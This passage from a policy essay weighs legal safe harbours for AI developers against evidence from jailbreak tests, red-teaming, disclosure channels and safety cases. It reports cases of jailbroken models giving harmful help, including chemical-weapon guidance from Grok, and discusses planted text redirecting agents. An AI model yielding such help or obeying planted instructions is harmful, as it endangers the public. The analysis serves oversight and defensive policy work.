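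HAWK's failure still did little harm, because nobody had deployed it. NIST publishes candidates and invites everyone to attack them before it chooses a standard. An AI developer could also open its safeguards to outside attackers before a wide release, although it would have to limit access to a model with dangerous abilities. A two-year review would be impossible because models are replaced within months. Even a few weeks would help, but the developer should expect a much higher chance that attackers will find new attacks after release than if the review had lasted two years.

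Cryptographers can also measure a design against a precise goal. They try to show that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have studied for years. Refusal training and filters have no equivalent, so a regulator can't require a change that should keep a model secure for a known number of extra years, as it could by requiring a longer encryption key. It can base an expiry date only on how quickly jailbreaks have appeared in the past.

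### Where models differ from certified chips

Chip evaluators already have to rethink their methods for devices that connect to the internet. In slides on attack scoring, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, points out that for these devices, remote attacks matter far more than physical ones, and describes attacks that scale as catastrophic. Developers regularly patch connected devices but often can't update smart cards. In all these respects, a language model is more like a connected device than a smart card.

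In Thiebeauld's example, nine of the 26 Common Criteria points came from repeating the attack, which still takes a skilled person with expensive equipment. Repeating a published jailbreak may take a few minutes and no equipment. If an evaluator added the scores for discovering and repeating an attack, a jailbreak that was extremely hard to discover could pass as a minor risk even though anyone could use it the next day. Reporting the two scores separately and setting a minimum for each would be safer, as long as the developer can keep the discovery from spreading.

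Under ENISA's rules, if breaking one smart card gives an attacker a master key that works on all of them, the evaluator gives no points for repeating the attack. A universal jailbreak is similar, except that a developer can block it after learning of it. A quick fix should therefore count in a model's favour, though it could hardly help a smart card with its software in permanent memory.

Evaluators would also find it harder to recognise a successful attack on a model than on a chip. An attacker either has a chip's secret key or doesn't, and anyone can check by using it, but a jailbroken answer may be incomplete, wrong or available in a textbook. A Common Criteria scheme for models would need experts to judge the answers as well as the attack, and the developer would have much more to dispute.

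## What evidence would justify a safe harbour

When a model is certified despite a flaw, buyers get less security than they paid for. If the certificate also gives the developer legal protection, people harmed by the flaw lose some or all of their right to compensation. A legislature should therefore require better evidence for a safe harbour than a buyer needs to choose between two models, and the evidence should be stronger the more protection the safe harbour grants.

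### From a limit on damages to full immunity

Safe harbours come in four main strengths, starting here with the weakest:

| Protection | Effect in a lawsuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on punitive damages | Victims can recover their losses, but not the extra sums that courts award as punishment | Texas SB 2610, for data breaches |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the victim produces evidence that it wasn't | California's SB 813, as amended in 2025 |
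| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves that it met the law's conditions | Ohio's data-protection law |
| Immunity | The victim recovers nothing, however careless the developer was | In effect, SB 813 before that amendment |

The Texas Legislature (2025) chose the mildest form of safe harbour. Since September 2025, victims of a data breach can't recover punitive damages from a Texas business with fewer than 250 employees if the business shows it was running a compliant cybersecurity programme at the time. They can still recover what the breach cost them.

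Ohio's 2018 law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, goes further by giving businesses a defence to negligence and similar claims over a data breach. To qualify, a business must have maintained and followed a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised security framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 family. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, counts only alongside another framework. When a framework changes, the business has one year from the new version's publication to conform to it.

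Ohio's conditions don't set a fixed threshold, though. The programme must also protect against "any anticipated threats", and its scale must suit the sensitivity of the data and the cost of the available tools. These requirements are close to the questions Judge Hand asked about the barge. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, by the law firm Vorys, warns that many of the frameworks have no standard certification process, so a business may struggle to prove that it conformed. A business that followed the law could therefore still not know until trial whether it has a defence.

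SB 813 originally also offered an "affirmative defence", but a far more generous one. It required only that the AI model or application was certified by a private organisation at the time of the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this "near total immunity" because it covered everyone except those guilty of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

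In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care that covered only developers. A presumption protects developers less than it seems to, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It mostly affects victims with little evidence, and a victim who can show that the developer ignored a warning could still win.

Texas also has a defence written specifically for AI. Under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through outside feedback or adversarial testing. It can also rely on its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. Unlike Ohio's defence, which rewards companies for having a programme, this one rewards them for looking for problems. But only the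 state's attorney general can enforce the act, which mainly bans systems built for harmful purposes. The defence wouldn't help a developer against an ordinary negligence claim by someone hurt after a jailbreak.

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a system that follows harmonised European standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover. The standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice for now, but only a harmonised standard would give them the presumption. Neither the presumption nor the code protects companies from lawsuits. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people injured by a defective product needn't prove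 that its maker was careless. The maker can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

### Where the proposals for AI stood in late 2026

A California Senate committee held SB 813 back in May 2025, and the bill returned in January 2026 without the presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The summary of the enacted law mentions no protection from liability. The law sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency designates organisations to assess AI systems independently, and the agency has until January 2028 to start. A companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

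California has therefore begun to build the institutions a safe harbour would need, without creating the safe harbour itself. That order makes sense because the state can find out how good the assessments are before anyone's right to compensation depends on them.

In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against the bill, which the company's spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

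In Congress, the most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says that large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties if they failed to do so. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the audits would happen twice a year and that the draft shields auditors from liability. Auditors would then have less to lose from a careless audit, and if a later law also protected developers that passed, a victim could have nobody to sue.

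The two representatives have since introduced the audit requirements as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, but had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising Reuters).

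Since then, the trend has been towards making developers easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft with that aim. Democrats won both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems. If suing becomes easier, developers will have more reason to ask for a safe harbour, and legislators will have more to offer in return for better safeguards.

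### Whether protection would make models safer

There is little evidence that the existing laws have improved security. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* predicts that SB 2610 will do "little to change the risk calculus" for businesses, partly because the law is narrow and doesn't define which businesses are "in" Texas. This is an opinion about incentives from a firm that defends companies and would like stronger protection.

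Researchers could measure the effect by comparing breaches in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues did this in 2011 for laws that make companies tell customers about data breaches, and found that identity theft fell by about 6%. A safe harbour is harder to study, because a business doesn't have to announce that it has adopted a framework and may never need the defence.

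Without such evidence, the case for protection rests on incentives. Supporters argue that developers will invest more in safeguards if doing so also protects them from lawsuits. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts a developer's expected liability by $3 million. The developer won't adopt it for that saving alone, but might if it also earned legal protection worth another $4 million. The public would benefit if the safeguard prevented far more than $3 million in harm. That is plausible for jailbreaks, because victims will often be unable to trace an attack to a particular chatbot. But the same difficulty makes lawsuits less of a threat, so protection from them is worth less to developers.

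Encouraging disclosure is a better argument for a safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks, because the record could later help a victim prove negligence. The same concern gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. If protection required developers to keep records and answer reports, they would have a reason to do both.

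The argument that a safe harbour gives developers certainty holds only if its terms are clear. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 even when the bill offered near-immunity, partly because it was unclear what "heightened care" or "acceptable mitigation of risk" meant. A vague safe harbour leaves developers as uncertain as a vague duty does, and they may also have spent money trying to qualify.

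On the other side, the California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer has little reason to keep looking for new risks. Suppose a developer has passed the required test and could add another safeguard for $1 million that would prevent $3 million in expected harm. Negligence law could make the developer liable for leaving it out. With immunity, the developer would save $1 million while other people bore the $3 million in expected harm, so it would have little financial reason to exceed the minimum standard. A presumption that victims can rebut would weaken the incentive to add safeguards much less, because victims could point to the missing one.

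A safe harbour also leaves some victims to bear their own losses. In other fields, lawmakers have paired legal protection with a compensation fund. Since the late 1980s, an American fund financed by a tax on each vaccine dose has paid people injured by routine vaccines without making them prove fault. An AI fund would need a way to decide whether a model contributed to an attack, and a single catastrophe could empty it.

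Consumer Attorneys of California argued that developers need no special protection, because they can already tell a court that they followed a good standard. If the standard was demanding, the court will probably find that the developer took reasonable care. If it was weak, the court can say so, as Hand did about the tug owners. A safe harbour needs to improve on this default, which it does only if meeting its conditions is such good evidence of care that arguing the point in each case would waste money.

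### How much a pass should count

Suppose 30% of systems are resistant, which might mean that a skilled team can't find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. A test passes 95% of the resistant systems but also 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 systems:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Not resistant | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 565 | 435 | 1,000 |

Only 285 of the 565 systems that pass, about 50%, are resistant, so a safe harbour based on this test would protect weak systems almost as often as resistant ones.

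The share of weak systems that pass matters most. If it fell from 40% to 5%, 35 weak systems would pass instead of 280, and 285 of the 320 passes, or 89%, would go to resistant systems. Making the test better at recognising resistant systems would hardly help. With 40% of weak systems still passing, only 52% of passes would go to resistant systems even if all 300 of them passed.

A failure is much more informative than a pass, even on the original test. Of the 435 systems that fail, 420 (97%) are weak. This supports using a basic test as a floor and suggests that lawmakers who attach consequences to such a test should start with failures. The version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 ruled out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A less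 cautious law could require a developer whose model fails to explain why releasing it was still reasonable.

Even the improved test can lose much of its value:

| Change to the improved test | Chance that a system that passed is resistant |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Developers may try three times, with independent results | 75% |
| Only 10% of systems are resistant in the first place | 68% |
| Questions leak, and 25% of weak systems pass | 62% |
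| A year goes by, and attackers learn to break 5% of the remaining resistant systems each month | 48% |

All these figures depend on which attackers a "resistant" system has to withstand, so the law must name those attackers.

### What a legislature would need to know

The figures of 95%, 40% and 5% are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any jailbreak test. A regulator could estimate them by having skilled teams run adaptive attacks on systems that have already taken the fixed test. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of weak systems pass, it would need to test about 60 weak systems and see all of them fail. That is a lot, since Gray Swan's tracker covers only 78 releases, many of them successive versions of the same model.

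The regulator would need fewer systems if the skilled teams attacked only those that pass. If ten passed and all ten then held out, the regulator could be 95% confident that at least 74% of systems that pass would hold out against such teams. If only three passed and all three held out, that figure would be 37%.

The results so far aren't encouraging. FAR.AI's static test found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the AI Security Institute had broken earlier versions of both models' cybersecurity safeguards within hours. Before giving much legal weight to a pass on a static test, a legislature should see a few models that passed one withstand a serious attempt to break their safeguards.

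The regulator also needs to know how quickly a pass loses its value. It could find out by attacking older models every few months with the latest methods. At the 5% monthly rate in the table, confidence would fall from 89% to 76% after three months and 65% after six. Lawmakers who wanted at least 75% would have to make each pass expire after about three months, so Ohio's one-year deadline would be far too long.

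An expiry date works only if the law also specifies the date on which the model must be certified. SB 813's presumption applied if the model was certified at the time of the injury. But an attacker might get dangerous instructions from a model in March and use them in June. If the model was certified in May, the developer would have been protected even though the model was uncertified when it gave the instructions. The presumption should instead depend on whether the model was certified on the day it gave them.

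Unseen questions, limits on retakes and independent testers would keep weak systems from passing too easily. Independence matters because a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The Judiciary Committee worried that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence under the original SB 813, and the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

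Anthropic's policy proposal, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would address part of this. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report and publish their conclusions, and government or pooled money could fund their work. A regulator could go further by assigning the evaluators. Finding enough of them would be harder. In the same analysis, the Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups describe the supply of AI auditors and auditing standards as "virtually non-existent".

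### Duties to accept reports and make repairs

No matter how good the test is, someone will eventually break a model that passed it. The harm then depends on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and how it responds, so safe harbour protection should also depend on the developer's speed and response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign an agreement not to discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without such an agreement, publish once the timing is settled, and warn other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

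At other companies, a jailbreak report may get no real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company behind Grok about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. If someone had later used that jailbreak, a safe harbour based on test scores alone could have protected the company.

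A law could make protection depend on a few duties:

- Accept reports from anyone all year, and take no legal action against researchers who act in good faith.
- Reply within a few days and grade the report on a published severity scale, with a right of appeal to an outside expert.
- Fix the problem, or restrict the affected capability, by a deadline that depends on the severity.
- Warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.
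- Publish how many reports arrived and how long the repairs took.

To discourage hasty fixes that block too much, the law should also make the developer rerun the test on harmless requests after each repair.

American evidence law already removes one reason for a company not to fix a flaw. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't use a company's later fix to prove negligence. The rule doesn't cover the warning that prompted the fix, though, so a developer may still prefer not to receive one. Making the reporting channel a condition of the safe harbour would help, because a company that ignored reports would lose its protection.

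Someone also has to decide whether a developer met its deadlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. How useful it is depends on whether developers respond, which a safe harbour could require them to do.

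None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people already have, so it could never fully meet a duty to repair. The developer would instead need to show that the model was safe enough to release even if attackers removed its safeguards.

### Safety cases

A developer could also earn protection by presenting a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in its setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must prepare safety cases.

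In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case for misuse safeguards. In it, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help. The developer then enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how far this extra effort would deter or defeat people planning real misuse. If the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer can release the AI model. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if the risk rises.

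In an invented example, 200 people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack. Unrestricted help from the model would raise each person's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, leading to 0.8 extra successful attacks a year. Red-teamers need about 30 hours of skilled work to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only 5% of the 200 would manage it. That lowers the expected number of extra successful attacks to 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

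Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that lets 90% of them through. While it works, the risk is 0.72 attacks a year. If the developer fixes it in a week, the year's total risk rises by about a third. If the fix takes 60 days, the total nearly quadruples. In this example, the extra 53 days add far more risk than a modest improvement in the original safeguards would remove, and no test before release could reveal this.

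A safety case covers things that a test score leaves out, including monitoring, repairs and the severity of the harm. It would also help a court. In the LabMD case, Judge Tjoflat objected that "reasonable" gave a judge no way to choose between two experts, but a safety case contains specific commitments from the developer. If it assumed that repairs would take a week and they took two months, the court wouldn't need an expert to see that the argument had failed.

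Many of the inputs are guesses, which weakens the case. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how many would give up after 30 hours. If the true share who get through is 25% instead of 5%, the risk is five times as high. The developer writes the case and wants to release the model, so it has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was full of errors. The people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A developer could make the same mistake if its model has had no known catastrophe.

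A safety case should therefore qualify for protection only after independent experts with enough access to repeat the measurements have tried to refute it. The experts should also publish the assumptions that most affect its conclusion. Even then, a rebuttable presumption is more suitable than a complete defence, because a victim's lawyers may uncover facts the experts never saw.

### A dated floor with open-ended testing above it

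Fixed tests are good at exposing weak systems, while skilled attackers can find problems that the tests miss. A law could require both:

> A court presumes that the developer took reasonable care if, on the day the model gave the harmful help, the model had an unexpired pass on the current floor test, an independent team had attacked the same configuration without a fixed script, and the developer had met its repair deadlines.

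The floor test would use unseen questions, an attacking program with a set budget, and a limit on how many harmless requests the model may block. It would have an edition number and an expiry date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours a similar approach to policy in general, with consensus safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow.

The independent team would report how many hours it spent, what access and skill it had, and what it found. It would not apply a pass mark. If a single jailbreak meant failure, hardly any developer would qualify, given the AI Security Institute's record of jailbreaking frontier models. The developer would have to repair serious problems before release or explain why they were tolerable. A minimum number of hours would prevent a team from testing a model for only an afternoon. Ten testers working 40 hours each at $300 an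 hour would cost $120,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

A developer would know in advance whether it had met the minimum standard and completed the required steps, but not how a court would view a weakness that the team found and the developer decided to tolerate. That is less certainty than a fixed test offers, but the developer would have a dated, independent record of what it knew at release.

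The minimum standard could still become the most the law requires of developers if courts treated the presumption as conclusive. The law should therefore state what defeats it, such as a jailbreak the developer knew about but didn't fix, a filter it loosened after the test, or an affordable safeguard its competitors were already using. A victim could prove each of these from records.

Better evidence could earn stronger protection:

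| Evidence | Protection it could justify |
|---|---|
| A current pass on the floor, a working channel for reports, and repairs made on time | No punitive damages |
| The same, plus open-ended testing by an independent team and a reviewed safety case | Rebuttable presumption of care |
| The same, plus several editions in which models that passed also resisted adaptive attacks, with a measured rate of decay | Affirmative defence, limited to the attackers and harms the tests covered |

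A developer could meet the conditions in the first row today if a regulator adopted a test like FAR.AI's and kept it up to date. A limit on punitive damages does little harm if the test turns out to be poor, because victims still recover their losses. The second row needs more independent testers than currently exist. The third needs a track record that would take years to build and that each new kind of attack could interrupt. No evidence in the table would justify full immunity, since even a very reliable test can't show that a developer acted carefully after taking it.

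These conditions should depend on what a model can do, and a developer's small size is a poor reason to relax them. Ohio adjusts its requirements to a business's resources, and Texas SB 2610 applies only to smaller firms. That is reasonable when a small firm holds fewer people's data, but a company with 50 employees can release a model that helps someone make a weapon. If necessary, public money should help small developers pay for testing.

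A safe harbour could offer stronger protection against prompt injection claims in one narrow area. Suppose an inspector confirms that untrusted text can't add actions to an agent's plan, and that every payment needs trusted details or the user's approval. Rewording an attack wouldn't weaken that evidence. An affirmative defence could then cover claims that planted text added an unauthorised payment, as long as the developer was running the design the inspector checked. It shouldn't cover claims about a misleading summary or a biased score, because the design doesn't prevent them.
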